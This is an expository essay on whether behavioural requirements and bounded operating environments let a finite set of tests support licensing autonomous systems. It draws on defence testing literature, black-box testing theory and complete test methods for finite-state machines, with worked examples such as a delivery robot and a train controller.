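# Can a Finite Set of Tests License an Autonomous System? Behavioural Requirements, Bounded Environments and the Evidence for a Licence

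## The hypothesis and what it would have to show

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or delivery drone, that chooses its own actions in situations its designers did not list one by one. Before it enters service, some authority has to decide what it may do and where. For conventional machinery, that decision is based heavily on tests. Engineers run the machine under a list of conditions, compare the results with the specification, and infer that it will behave the same way in use. This inference is harder to defend for an autonomous system, because it can meet far more situations than anyone can test.

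One response is to reduce what the tests must show. The authority could state its requirements as behaviour that an observer can check, and permit the machine to work only in an environment with stated limits. The hypothesis is that these two steps narrow the relation between the machine's inputs and outputs enough for a finite set of tests to support a licence.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

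The idea grew out of American defence research. In 2011 the Secretary of Defense named autonomy as one of seven priorities for science and technology spending, and the Pentagon later formed an Autonomy Community of Interest to coordinate the work. Its testing and verification group set out a programme in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), which said that testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs was becoming "an unachievable goal" for autonomous systems. The number of cases grows exponentially with the conditions and interactions considered, and other actors in the environment respond to what the machine does. The group also complained that nobody was writing verifiable requirements for autonomous systems. It hoped that an autonomous agent might one day build up precedent through past performance, somewhat as case law does, with "training"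 as a method of certification.

The Air Force Research Laboratory was working on the same problem. Clark, Kearns and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, documented a year-long study of what makes safety-critical autonomous systems hard to certify. The laboratory then sponsored a project, "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems". Young (2016), one of the working group's three chairs, described its aims in conference slides titled *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*. The project was to examine how the services train human operators and what it would take to document the "pedigree" of a learning algorithm in a comparable way, and to report on the benefits and problems of licensing autonomous technology task by task.

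*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes to grant and widen licences on accumulated evidence of dependable behaviour. It was the main product of the project, which was carried out by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research institute in Virginia. The hypothesis is in a companion volume of appendices, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems: Technical Areas* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), in the appendix on modelling and simulation by Don Davis and Don Strausberger. They describe it as implicit in evidence-based licensure. It holds that stating requirements at the level of behaviour, and setting bounds on the inputs, "sufficiently constrains the input/output relationships" for someone to define a finite test suite.

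Davis and Strausberger did not argue for this hypothesis, which entered the literature as an assumption that a method appeared to need. They promised a use case exploring it in the next section, but the published volume contains none. A page or so later they conceded that generating evidence comprehensive enough to rule out every undesirable output remained a fundamental challenge. Young's slides, from the same month as the IDA papers, record no plans for further studies of the subject after this one.

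Parts of the surrounding programme lasted longer. In a later summary based partly on the 2016 paper, the Institute for Defense Analyses observed that certification by military bodies was still poorly integrated with system development. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers "task-based certifications" along with continuous testing and run-time assurance, which means watching a system in use and stepping in when it crosses a limit. Licensing by task is therefore still being considered in defence testing, and what a finite set of tests contributes to it is still an open question.

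### A delivery robot and the terms it needs

A city might give a firm a licence to run a small delivery robot on its pavements on dry days, between sunrise and sunset. Tate and colleagues use "licence" in its everyday sense of permission from an authority to pursue certain kinds of activity in specified environments. Their model is the ordinary driving licence, which does not cover motorcycles or buses. They add that a licence reflects enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof of dependability beyond all doubt. Because the licence rests on evidence, the authority can also withdraw it if the evidence changes.

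The city will require the robot to do some things, such as give way to pedestrians, and forbid others, such as entering the roadway except at a crossing. These are behavioural-level requirements because they concern what the robot does, as seen from outside. A requirement that the obstacle detector run twenty times a second is not behavioural, since it concerns how the firm built the machine. A city that tests only behaviour can give the same examination to two robots of quite different design without reading the software of either. Davis and Strausberger stress that the prohibitions matter as much as the things the system is supposed to do. They also use "behaviour" more broadly than usual, to include how a system chooses its course of action. An outside observer can judge that only if the robot keeps a record of its reasons, and the record then becomes one more output to examine.

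The robot's bounded environment is the stated set of conditions and inputs that claims about the robot cover, in this case dry pavements by day. The technical appendices set similar limits for an imaginary autonomous lorry, which has no licence for snow, and a delivery drone, which has none for winds above a certain speed. For driverless vehicles, the corresponding term is the operational design domain.

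A person or program must also decide whether the robot did well in a given test. Software testers call this an oracle. Tate and colleagues divide it into three parts: a standard of desirable behaviour (the "answer key"), a way to compare what happened with that standard (the "grader") and a way to express the result (the "score"). An oracle need not identify the best action in advance. As they point out, choosing a path across rough ground is difficult, but recognising afterwards that the robot got stuck is easy.

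A test case consists of inputs and a way to judge the result. For the robot, the inputs might be a pavement two metres wide, an approaching pushchair, and a dog on a lead between the robot and the pushchair. A test suite is a set of test cases.

### The claim in symbols

Three letters are enough to state what a licence claims. Let E be the set of input histories that the licence permits. An input history is everything the robot has received since it started up, from its sensors and from its operators. Single inputs would not do, because the right response often depends on what came before: an empty pavement calls for more caution if a child ran behind a parked van two seconds ago. Let R be the set of acceptable pairs, each consisting of an input history and an output. Let S be the robot's actual behaviour, so that S(x) is what it does after history x. The licence then claims:

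for every x in E, the pair (x, S(x)) lies in R.

R is a set of pairs because most situations allow more than one acceptable response. When the robot meets the pushchair, it may stop, slow down or move aside. The literature on software testing treats requirements similarly. *Complete Requirements-based Testing* (2021) defines an elementary requirement as a triple: a state of a reference model, an input, and the set of outputs admissible for that input in that state. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) uses a more abstract definition, in which requirements oblige a system to show certain behaviours or prohibit it from showing others, and a behaviour may be a set of input/output pairs.

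The formula still holds for two more complicated kinds of robot. If the robot can respond differently to identical histories, S(x) stands for everything it might do, and all of it has to be acceptable. If the robot learns, its history has to go back to the first day of its training, so E contains histories that are months long.

A test suite T is a finite subset of E. If the robot passes and the oracle has judged correctly, the city knows that (x, S(x)) lies in R for every x in T. The hypothesis is about whether the city can infer from this that the same holds for every x in E.

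Stating the requirements fixes R and drawing the bounds fixes E, but neither step fixes S. Suppose the test suite T leaves out at least one permitted history, x*, and some possible response to x* would be unacceptable. For example, x* might end with a low sun directly behind a pedestrian in a reflective jacket. One robot behaves acceptably everywhere in E, and a second is identical except that it responds unacceptably after x*. Both pass every test in T with identical records, but the licence claim is true only of the first. Writing R or drawing E more carefully will not distinguish the robots, because both face the same requirements within the same bounds.

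The phrase "input/output relationships" in the original wording hides this difficulty because it can mean either the relationships that the authority allows or the ones that the machine actually exhibits. Requirements and bounds constrain what the authority allows, but people run tests because they are unsure what the machine does.

The two constraints are still useful. Bounds exclude conditions nobody has examined, such as snow and darkness, from the claim, so the tests have less to cover. Behavioural requirements specify what the oracle must check, so it can measure the distance to the nearest pedestrian and ignore thousands of motor commands. They also let testers group histories that call for the same response and try a few from each group. But these groups reflect what the city wants from the robot, and the robot's software may divide the same histories differently.

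If the city could shrink E until the tests covered all of it, so that T equals E, passing the suite would establish the claim directly. This is feasible for simple devices, but the robot has too many possible histories. A ten-minute trip with one sensor reading every tenth of a second contains 6,000 readings. Even if each reading were only a yes or no, there would be 2^6000 possible histories, a number with more than 1,800 digits, and real sensors deliver far more information than that. Pedestrians who react to the robot make full coverage even harder. The IDA appendix on requirements concludes that, because a system's decisions and those of outside actors affect each other, only the simplest autonomous systems can be tested entirely through controlled experiments.

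The hypothesis therefore needs a third ingredient to connect the tested histories with the untested ones. It might be an assumption about S, for example that the robot's software has a limited number of internal states, or that it treats similar situations alike. It might come from sampling: if testers draw cases at random from the situations the robot will meet in use, the results support an estimate of how often it fails. Or it might be knowledge from outside the tests, such as a mathematical proof about part of the software or a record of safe operation. One could also hold that nothing available is strong enough to make the connection.

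### Four meanings of "enough"

The original wording of the hypothesis doesn't specify what would make a finite suite enough. Read literally, the hypothesis requires only that someone can define a finite suite, which is trivially true. Davis and Strausberger define a test suite as a finite set of test cases, so even a single afternoon of tests with the pushchair and the dog would qualify. They plainly meant more than this, because they state the hypothesis right after raising their worry about "state space explosion" and demanding test cases that yield sufficient evidence that the system will not misbehave.

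On a stronger reading, the suite is conclusive, so if the robot passes every case in T, then (x, S(x)) lies in R for every x in E. Testing theory has results of this type. *Complete Requirements-based Testing* obtains suites with guaranteed fault coverage, meaning that they are certain to expose any fault of a stated kind, for deterministic machines with a finite number of states. Torabi Dashti and Basin instead treat a test as an attempt to refute the hypothesis that a system meets its requirement, and they characterise which requirements black-box tests can refute and which they can verify.

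Statistical sufficiency is a weaker requirement. To meet it, the suite must support a statement such as "with 95 per cent confidence, the robot behaves unacceptably on fewer than one trip in ten thousand". Such a statement covers all but a small share of the x that will occur, rather than every x in E, and it requires a probability distribution over E that matches actual use. A city might accept this kind of statement about scuffed shop fronts but not about injured children.

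On the remaining reading, the suite is enough only when combined with design analysis, operating history and monitoring in service, and the authority judges all the evidence together. This reading fits the IDA papers best, since their licensing method uses test performance as one type of evidence among several. It is also the hardest to refute. If the authority relies mostly on the other evidence, a modest suite can always be "enough", and the hypothesis loses much of its content unless someone specifies what the tests have to contribute.

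The first of four positions on the hypothesis is that no finite set of tests can be enough to license a system of this kind. The second is that a finite suite can be conclusive if the system satisfies stated assumptions. The third bases the licence on a finite random sample, which gives a probability rather than a guarantee. The fourth treats tests as one part of a body of evidence that keeps growing after the licence is granted.

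Three questions divide them, one each about R, E and S. The first is whether the behavioural requirements can be complete and whether an oracle can judge if they are met. If R omits a danger, a robot can pass every test and still do harm. The second is whether the environment stays within its bounds. The claim covers only histories in E, and a summer shower can take the robot outside them in a minute. The third is whether results on tested inputs carry over to untested ones. That depends on S, which the authority knows only through the tests and whatever else it can learn about the machine.

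## The view that no finite set of tests can be enough

Testers of autonomous systems generally start by observing that nobody can test one completely. Tate (2019) wrote in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that the normal sequence of tests "cannot possibly" check such a system in every context where it might have to decide something. James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki, who wrote the appendix on formal methods (the mathematical analysis of software) in Tate and colleagues' technical volume, expected autonomous systems to be too complex for future testing methods as well as present ones. But incomplete testing is normal in engineering, and lifts are licensed despite it. The conclusion that no finite set of tests could ever be enough therefore needs a stronger argument.

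### Different machines, identical results

The example of the two robots with identical test records generalises. If E is infinite, any finite suite omits some history, and a critic can describe a second robot that passes the suite but misbehaves on that history. Adding the missing history to the suite doesn't help, because the larger suite is still finite.

Tighter bounds do not help either if a variable is continuous. Let f(d) be the robot's speed when the nearest pedestrian is d metres ahead, and suppose the licence covers distances from 1 to 10 metres. The testers try n distances, d₁ to dₙ, and find an acceptable speed at each. Now imagine a second robot whose speed is

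g(d) = f(d) + c(d − d₁)²(d − d₂)² … (d − dₙ)²,

where c is a positive number. At every tested distance one of the brackets is zero, so the two robots travel at the same speed. At any other distance the added term is positive, and a large enough c takes the second robot over the limit. If the city narrows the licence to distances between 4 and 5 metres, infinitely many distances remain and the same construction works. The second robot need not even move jerkily, since g is as smooth as f. To rule it out, the testers would have to know how steeply the robot's speed can change between neighbouring distances, and neither the requirements nor the bounds tell them that.

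Real sensors deliver a limited number of distinct values. If a robot measures distance to the nearest centimetre, the range from 1 to 10 metres contains only 901 readings, and testers could try them all. But the robot also has a memory, so even when the inputs are few, trying each one may not reveal everything it can do. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine with a finite number of internal states, and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same outcome, although some further experiment would tell them apart. Fields (2012) quotes and explains the theorem in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. The proof relies on the fact that the same record of inputs and outputs may show everything a small machine can do or only part of what a larger machine can do. Observations can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states,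 but not that it has no more.

Suppose, for example, that the robot's software counts the kerbs it has crossed and stores the count in a memory location that can hold numbers only up to 65,535. At the 65,536th kerb the count returns to zero, and a fault makes the robot skip its check for traffic. Testers who watch the robot cross its first 60,000 kerbs flawlessly have seen nothing that distinguishes it from a robot without the fault.

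Torabi Dashti and Basin reach a related result by a different argument in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*. Their tester sees only inputs and outputs, and does not know whether the system always responds to the same input in the same way. Each test shows something the system can do, but no test shows that it cannot also do something else. Tests can therefore refute a prohibition but never verify it. One entry into the roadway away from a crossing refutes the claim that the robot enters it only at crossings, but no number of trips without a violation proves that claim. The opposite holds for obligations, meaning things the system must be able to do, so one completed delivery proves that the robot can deliver. The licence claim is a prohibition in this sense, even where the city words it as a duty, because "give way to pedestrians" forbids every other response to a pedestrian.

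The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He was thinking of the enormous number of possible inputs. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result does not depend on that number. It would hold even if the tester could run infinitely many tests, because a robot that handled a history well yesterday might respond to the same history differently today.

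Ordinary development can produce these rival machines. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) discusses developers who run a set of simulations, fix whatever fails, and repeat the same simulations until the system passes. The finished system is free of the bugs those simulations can find, but it may still contain others that appear only in slightly different situations. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox. New simulations would expose some of the remaining bugs, but the new set would have the same limitation.

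### Counting histories

Suppose the robot makes 20 decisions on an errand and receives one of ten distinguishable inputs before each. There are then 10^20 possible histories. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years. If testing were ten times faster, the same amount of time would cover an errand with only one more decision.

Unlike the previous argument, this one allows that a suite covering every history exists. The obstacle is that nobody could finish it.

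The figure of 10^20 assumes, however, that each history could produce a different response. If the robot reacted only to its latest input, ten tests would cover everything. If it reacted to the latest three, 1,000 would do. To use these smaller numbers, testers have to know how far back the robot's memory reaches, and Moore's theorem implies that they cannot learn this by observing it from outside. The counting argument therefore weakens as testers learn more about the robot's design, but testers of autonomous systems may know little about the design. The testing group of the Autonomy Community of Interest, in its strategy for the Department of Defense, warned that autonomous decisions are "not necessarily memoryless" and that the space to be tested therefore includes sequences of situations over time as well as the current one.

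### The Community of Interest's four challenges

The group named four lasting challenges for testing autonomous systems: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour and human-machine communication.

The group called the exponential growth in the number of cases "state-space explosion". It added that the space of possible decisions is either too complex to search or non-deterministic, so that one input can have several outcomes. It knew of no established metrics for judging success in such a space.

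Unpredictable environments further increase the number of possible encounters. When the delivery robot moves left to avoid a pushchair, the parent may move the same way, and the robot then has to respond to a situation it helped to create. Testers cannot script the parent's movements in advance. If the robot could also respond to each of the ten inputs in any of three unpredictable ways, the number of possible encounters over 20 decisions would rise from 10^20 to 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29.

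Tate made the point more strongly, writing that for establishing dependability the environment "might as well be an adversary". An enemy can jam a sensor or feed it false signals, and a complex environment can have the same effects without anyone intending them. Low sun can blind a camera, and a shop window can reflect a pedestrian who is standing somewhere else. On this view, testers should not assume that a weakness will stay hidden because no one is looking for it.

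Testers usually limit the number of tests by varying the factors that seem important and ignoring the rest. Emergent behaviour undermines this method because, as the Department of Defense group warned, it can arise from interactions between small, seemingly insignificant factors. For example, a short radio delay and a slightly dirty lens might each be harmless alone but together make the robot brake too late. The group also asked whether any test environment would be faithful enough to reproduce such effects. Edmonson and Chaki list race conditions, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of events, among the things that limit what testers can understand and therefore test.

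According to the group, existing certification removes the need for "trust" by testing and simulating every possible situation. Where that is impossible, operators have to judge how far to rely on the machine and when to take over, which is why human-machine communication matters.

The group considered exhaustive testing out of reach, but it did not conclude that autonomous systems must stay out of service. It recommended confining learning and adaptive systems within limits, partly so that the armed forces could use them without such tests. It also rejected as misguided the assumption that software already in use had been tested exhaustively. Tate and colleagues likewise observed that the four challenges are not unique to autonomous systems, although autonomy and learning make them worse. These writers argue against relying on tests alone, but they do not claim that tests can never support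 a licence.

### An argument from the definition of autonomy

The group's definitions suggest another objection, which would hold even if testing took no time. In the Department of Defense document, an automated system works with little or no help from an operator but performs only the specific actions it was designed to perform. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. Someone has to anticipate a situation to write a test case for it, so it seems that no test suite can contain the situations that distinguish an autonomous system from an automated one.

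If this is right, bounding the environment leads to a dilemma. Suppose the city lists every situation the robot may meet. A finite set of tests might then cover the list, but the robot would be merely automated. If the city leaves some situations out, the robot can count as autonomous, but the tests will miss exactly the situations that matter.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written on behalf of a working group of robotics specialists. They class a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even if it works independently and intelligently, because strict control of its surroundings makes all its decisions predictable. But real-world environments contain "unknown unknowns" that designers neither foresee nor understand. They argue that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the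 main way to verify autonomous systems.

But an authority can bound an environment without listing what is in it. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes. It might first earn a licence for light winds over flat terrain, then one for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally one for general operations. Anyone with a wind gauge and a map can tell whether a flight falls under the first licence, even without a list of permitted flights. Operational design domains work the same way. The definition that Leahy and colleagues quote includes restrictions on geography, time of day and road features. An environment within such bounds may still contain something nobody foresaw, such as a kite over flat terrain, so the system can remain autonomous there.

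The objection also depends on who must anticipate the situations. An independent examiner can devise a situation that the drone's designers never considered. The drone's response is then evidence of how it handles something new to its designers, though not of how it would handle every new situation. Tate and colleagues regard consistently appropriate responses to unforeseen situations as an important part of gaining confidence that a system has really learned.

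The argument from definition therefore fails to show that bounds and autonomy are incompatible, but the reply to it does not establish that a finite set of tests is enough. The bounds describe conditions rather than list situations, so many situations within them will remain untested, and the argument from identical results applies to each one.

### What the arguments rule out

That is enough to defeat the hypothesis in its unconditional form, in which behavioural requirements and bounds make a finite suite conclusive by themselves.

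However, the critic's argument works only if the critic may propose any machine at all. Moore, as Fields quotes him, was writing about "a completely unknown machine", to be picked out from the class of all sequential machines. But engineers usually know something about how the machine works, and this can exclude many of the machines the critic could propose. *Automata, experiments with*, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, likewise notes that no algorithm can identify every machine of one standard type from its behaviour if the number of states is unknown, so researchers pose the problem for machines from a given class.

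Testers can learn much more about a machine if they know an upper limit on its number of states. According to earlier studies reported in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, testers who know this limit and the possible inputs can recover a structure equivalent to the machine's own, assuming they can return the machine to its starting state whenever they like. With such a limit, testers of the robot that counts kerbs could work out how long a faultless record had to be before it counted as evidence. Complete test suites, which catch every faulty system in a stated class, depend on assumptions of this sort.

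Knowing that a system is deterministic also helps. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* shows that one observation can then refute claims that tests could not otherwise refute, because the observed response is the only one the system can give. Inspecting the source code can go further and establish that certain behaviours are absent. This knowledge does not come from the tests themselves, and it may stop being true if the system keeps learning in service.

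The same reasoning explains why the argument does not stop anyone from licensing a lift. In principle, a lift could behave perfectly through a million tests and then fail because of a hidden counter. Engineers dismiss this possibility because they know how the lift works. A critic of autonomous systems has to show that comparable knowledge about the system in question is missing or too weak, and logic alone cannot show that.

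The arguments also don't establish how likely a faulty rival is. Suppose that all 10^20 histories were equally likely and exactly one of them led to a failure. A fleet of robots completing a million errands a day would then fail about once every 270 billion years. If half the histories led to failure, a handful of randomly chosen tests would almost certainly reveal a failure. Exhaustive testing is impossible in both cases. An authority willing to accept a stated risk needs to know how often failures would occur in use, which it cannot work out from the number of untested histories.

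## The view that a finite suite can be conclusive under stated assumptions

In complete testing, the testers define a class of machines, which software testers call the fault domain, and assume that the system belongs to it. A critic can then no longer propose just any machine as a counterexample. The testers build a suite that exposes every faulty machine in the class.

*Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) divides completeness into two properties, soundness and exhaustiveness. A suite is sound if every correct system in the fault domain passes it, and exhaustive if every incorrect one fails at least one test. An exhaustive suite that is not sound may fail some correct systems, which inconveniences the manufacturer but does not endanger the public.

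*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) describes the choice of class as a compromise between making realistic assumptions about the faults a system may contain and keeping the suite small enough to run.

### Machines with a limited number of states

The classic theory concerns finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states and always begins in the same one. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state, so the current state contains everything the machine retains from its history.

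The testers' specification is such a machine, with n states. They assume that the system behaves like some machine with at most m states, where m is at least n. They want to know whether the system gives the same outputs as the specification for every sequence of inputs. This is stricter than the licence claim, because the specification allows only one response to each history.

Suppose the delivery robot contains a small software module that decides whether it may cross a road. The module receives the input p when a remote operator permits a crossing, and k when the robot reaches a kerb. Each permission is good for one crossing. The module is modelled on a turnstile that Vaandrager and Melse use as an example, and its specification has two states:

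| State | Response to p | Response to k |
|---|---|---|
| No permission (start) | no output; go to "permission" | output "stop"; stay |
| Permission | no output; stay | output "cross"; go to "no permission" |

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun S. Chow in 1978 independently published a way to build complete suites for such machines, the W-method. Every test joins three pieces:

- a sequence from a set P, which contains one way of reaching each state of the specification (here the empty sequence and p);
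- any sequence of at most m − n + 1 inputs, including the empty one;
- a sequence from a set W, whose outputs tell the states apart (here k alone, because the module answers "stop" in one state and "cross" in the other).

If I is the set of inputs, the suite is T = P · I^(≤ m−n+1) · W, where the dots mean "followed by".

Suppose first that the testers assume the module has no more states than its specification, so m = 2. The middle piece is then empty, p or k, and the combinations are k, pk, kk, ppk and pkk. Since k and pk are the beginnings of longer combinations, only kk, ppk and pkk are needed as tests. These three tests contain eight inputs in total, and they are enough to establish how the module will respond to a sequence of a million inputs.

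A module that passes outputs "stop" when k is sent at the start and "cross" when k is sent after p, so it has at least two states. By assumption it has no others, so a tester can identify its current state by sending k and reading the output. The three tests check in this way where each of the four transitions leads. In pkk, for instance, the module outputs "cross" for the first k and "stop" for the second, so the first k must have returned it to its starting state. All four transitions match the specification, so the module will give the specified outputs for every sequence of inputs.

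The result depends on the bound. A module with a hidden third state could stop correctly at the first kerb after a permitted crossing, cross without permission at the next, and still pass all three tests. If the testers set m = 3, the middle piece can be two inputs long and the suite grows to six tests, one of which, pkkk, exposes the fault.

The reasoning extends to larger machines, and Huang and Peleska (2026) prove it for a variant of the method in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*. A system that passes has given n different sets of answers to W after the sequences in P, so it has at least n states, and at most m − n remain undiscovered. If there are any, at least one is a single input away from a state the tests have already reached, so m − n further inputs are enough to reach them all. The remaining input in the middle piece tries every transition from every state,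 and W identifies the state each transition leads to.

The last step is to show that the two machines match. If two tested sequences bring the system to the same state, it gives the same outputs for W after both. Since those outputs are correct, both sequences must also bring the specification to the same state. Each state of the system therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the specification. Every transition gives the right output and leads to a state that corresponds to the right state of the specification, so no input sequence, however long, can reveal a difference.

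The proof also needs a reliable way to return the system to its starting state before each test. A restart is enough for the kerb module. A robot that keeps learning has no such starting state unless the firm can restore its earlier software exactly.

### What a looser bound costs

With ten inputs and no extra states, there are ten middle sequences of the greatest length. With five extra states there are 10^6, and the testers must combine each one with every sequence in P and W. If the specification has 20 states and one sequence is enough to tell them apart, the suite contains about 20 million tests.

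No method can avoid this growth when testers cannot see inside the system. Moore illustrated this with combination locks in his 1956 paper. Suppose the specification has one state and requires that a device with ten buttons never open. A faulty device with six states opens after one specific sequence of six buttons, and any wrong button sends it back to the start. There are 10^6 possible combinations, and testers can rule one out only by entering it. Each press completes at most one sequence of six, so ruling out every such lock takes at least a million presses. The exponent 6 is m − n + 1, as in the W-method.

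A tester who sees only inputs and outputs also has little reason to choose a small m. Vaandrager and Melse therefore call the long interest in such suites somewhat surprising, pointing out that each additional yes-or-no variable can double a program's number of states. One forgotten variable in a program with 50 states could mean 50 extra states, and ten inputs would then give 10^51 middle sequences.

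Their remedy is to replace the direct limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the system lies within k inputs of a state that the sequences in P reach. They prove that suites from the W-method, built with k in place of m − n, are also complete for this new class of systems. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the class for k = 2 includes machines with up to 9,309 states, whereas the old guarantee covered at most 57. The new guarantee does not cover the combination lock either, because the lock's last state is more than k inputs from any state that the sequences in P reach.

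Vaandrager and Melse acknowledge that it is an open question whether real faults tend to lie this close to the surface. They cite one encouraging experiment, in which Hübner, Huang and Peleska planted faults in a speed monitor for trains and an airbag controller. Suites built by the W-method and a close relative found more of these faults than conventional random testing did, even when the faulty program lay outside the assumed class. A complete suite may therefore still be good at finding faults when the program lies outside that class, but its guarantee no longer holds, so an authority could not treat a pass as conclusive.

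### From continuous inputs to a few classes

The kerb module has two inputs, but a distance sensor has a continuous range. Symbolic finite-state machines handle this by attaching conditions and formulas to their transitions. A condition, or guard, might be "the nearest pedestrian is within 3 metres", and a formula might set the robot's speed in metres per second to a tenth of the pedestrian's distance in metres. The machine still has finitely many states, guards and formulas, though each guard covers infinitely many inputs.

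The oldest way to test such a machine is to divide the inputs into classes and try one member of each. This relies on the uniformity assumption that if the system responds correctly to one member of a class in a given state, it responds correctly to all of them. Suppose the robot must slow down when a pedestrian is within 3 metres, but a programmer has typed 2.5. Tests at 1 metre and 5 metres both pass, yet the robot does not slow down for a pedestrian between 2.5 and 3 metres away. The assumption fails because the program responds differently to distances that the specification puts in the same class.

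Huang and Peleska replace uniformity with a weaker assumption, that the testers have a finite list of the guards and formulas the program might use. The testers need not know where the program's actual boundaries lie. They choose inputs by two rules. At least one test input must lie in each overlap between a guard in the specification and a guard on the list. And if two formulas that might apply in an overlap give different results anywhere in it, at least one test input must be one for which they differ. If the list includes a threshold of 2.5 metres, the rules require a test between 2.5 and 3 metres.

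In one of their examples, the input can be any whole number. Six guards sort the numbers by sign, by whether they are even, and by whether they lie strictly between −10 and 10. Five formulas calculate the outputs. The general bound allows up to 210 test inputs, but the four inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14 are enough. In one state, a faulty program sorts numbers by sign when it should separate odd from even. Entering 7 and then 14 reveals the fault, because the second output should be 14 but the program gives 15.

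Their main theorem is that if two machines agree on all sequences of the chosen inputs, they agree on all sequences of any inputs. To prove this, they take any sequence and replace each input with a chosen one that satisfies the same guards in both machines. Each machine then follows the same path as before. The machines agree on the chosen inputs, which the testers picked to expose any difference between the formulas, so the formulas must agree on the original inputs too. The W-method can then supply a finite set of sequences to run.

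This rules out the rival robot whose speed was correct only at the tested distances, provided that its formula is not on the list. The theorem also requires the machine to be deterministic, and its outputs may depend on its state and current input but not on stored numerical values. The testers must again have an upper bound on its number of states. Huang and Peleska have proved their constructions correct but leave experimental evaluation to future work.

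### Complete suites for modules, scenarios for the train

In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) propose how to use such suites in certifying autonomous trains, cars and aircraft. Their position paper combines existing theories and works through an example, but leaves a detailed evaluation for later.

The example is the controller of a driverless freight train. The controller receives a position estimate with a confidence value, the train's speed, a signal that is 1 when a sensor detects an obstacle, and permission to travel as far as a given point. It can accelerate, coast or brake. The inputs are continuous, but the guards in the model divide them into 28 classes. One class contains every situation where the power is on, the track is clear, the destination is far away, the position is reliable and the train is going too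 fast.

Treating each class as a single input turns the model into an ordinary finite-state machine with six states. The H-method, a relative of the W-method, then yields about 600 tests of at most four steps each. To run them, the testers replace each class with one of its members, such as a particular speed and position.

In Eder and colleagues' approach, testers do not have to guess m, because the source code of safety-critical software has to be available and analysts can count the states and compare the guards without running the program. If the program has the same guards as the model and no additional states, testing one member of each class is enough, and passing the suite proves that the code is logically correct. Without this inspection, testers might have to allow for an unnoticed yes-or-no variable. If that variable raised the number of states from six to twelve, the W-method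 would need 28^7 middle sequences, or about 13 billion. The wider guarantee that Vaandrager and Melse found would not necessarily help, because they show by counterexample that it can fail for the H-method.

The paper does not recommend complete suites for the whole train. Module tests take the shortest route to each state, often through events that would hardly ever happen on a railway. In one, the train sets off towards a distant destination, appears in the next step to have almost arrived, is then far away again, and is still accelerating when the test ends. Such tests are a reasonable way to check code, but they don't establish that a train can complete a journey.

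For the whole train, Eder and colleagues therefore propose scenarios, each made up of a route and a set of events such as obstacles or unreliable position readings. Software agents would choose and coordinate the tests, most of them in simulation and some on the real train. Together, the tests on the real train should exercise every transition that the module models use in normal operation. This coverage is a weaker result than completeness, because a transition that works in one test may fail when a different sequence of events leads to it.

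Even the module's proof covers only part of what would have to be shown for a licence. It establishes that the controller matches its model, but someone must still show that the model meets the requirements. The aviation standard that the paper follows calls for a traceable link from each requirement to the tests that check it, and Eder and colleagues suggest a second suite for this purpose. Also, because the obstacle signal is an input to the controller, the 600 tests can establish that the train brakes whenever the signal is 1, but not that the signal is 1 whenever a cow is on the track.

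### Reducing traffic to its hardest cases

Nobody has a complete six-state model of a driverless car. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ask what would make a modest number of tests informative without one.

They judge test methods by effectiveness, meaning how quickly, cheaply and comprehensively they find defects, and by validity, meaning that they avoid false rejection and false acceptance. A car is falsely rejected when a test requires something it cannot physically do, or when another vehicle causes the accident by breaking the rules. In one analysis they cite, other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 accidents generated by a testing tool. A car is falsely accepted when it passes by luck. For example, a car that ignores merging traffic will usually get through a merge unharmed, because the other vehicle is usually not close enough to hit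 it. A useful test is one that the car would fail if it did not change its speed.

Li and colleagues find the hardest fair tests by comparing which manoeuvres would be safe in each situation. One situation is at least as critical as another if every manoeuvre that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. They apply this to simple conflicts in which the car must give way to one arriving vehicle and may have another vehicle ahead of it on its route. These conflicts are hardest when the arriving vehicle travels at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead is stationary. The four remaining variables are the car's speed and the distances of all three vehicles from the point where their paths meet.

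Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to accelerate to the meeting point, and the speed limit is 15 metres per second. The arriving vehicle must be at least 4 × 15 = 60 metres away. If the car would then need 12 metres to stop, the stationary vehicle must be at least 12 metres beyond the meeting point. At these distances, the car can only just go safely. If either distance is shorter, it must wait, and if both are longer, the task is easier. A test near the limit could therefore stand for a range of easier situations.

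That inference needs a property Li and colleagues call rationality, which means that a car that passes a harder test also passes the easier ones. They add a second property, determinacy, which lets one test also cover tests that begin at its later stages. If a car brakes safely from 30 metres per second, it should also brake safely when a test starts it at a speed and position that it passed through while slowing. Both properties are regularity assumptions. They let a tester generalise from one traffic situation to others, as uniformity does within an input class. Without them, each success is evidence about one situation only.

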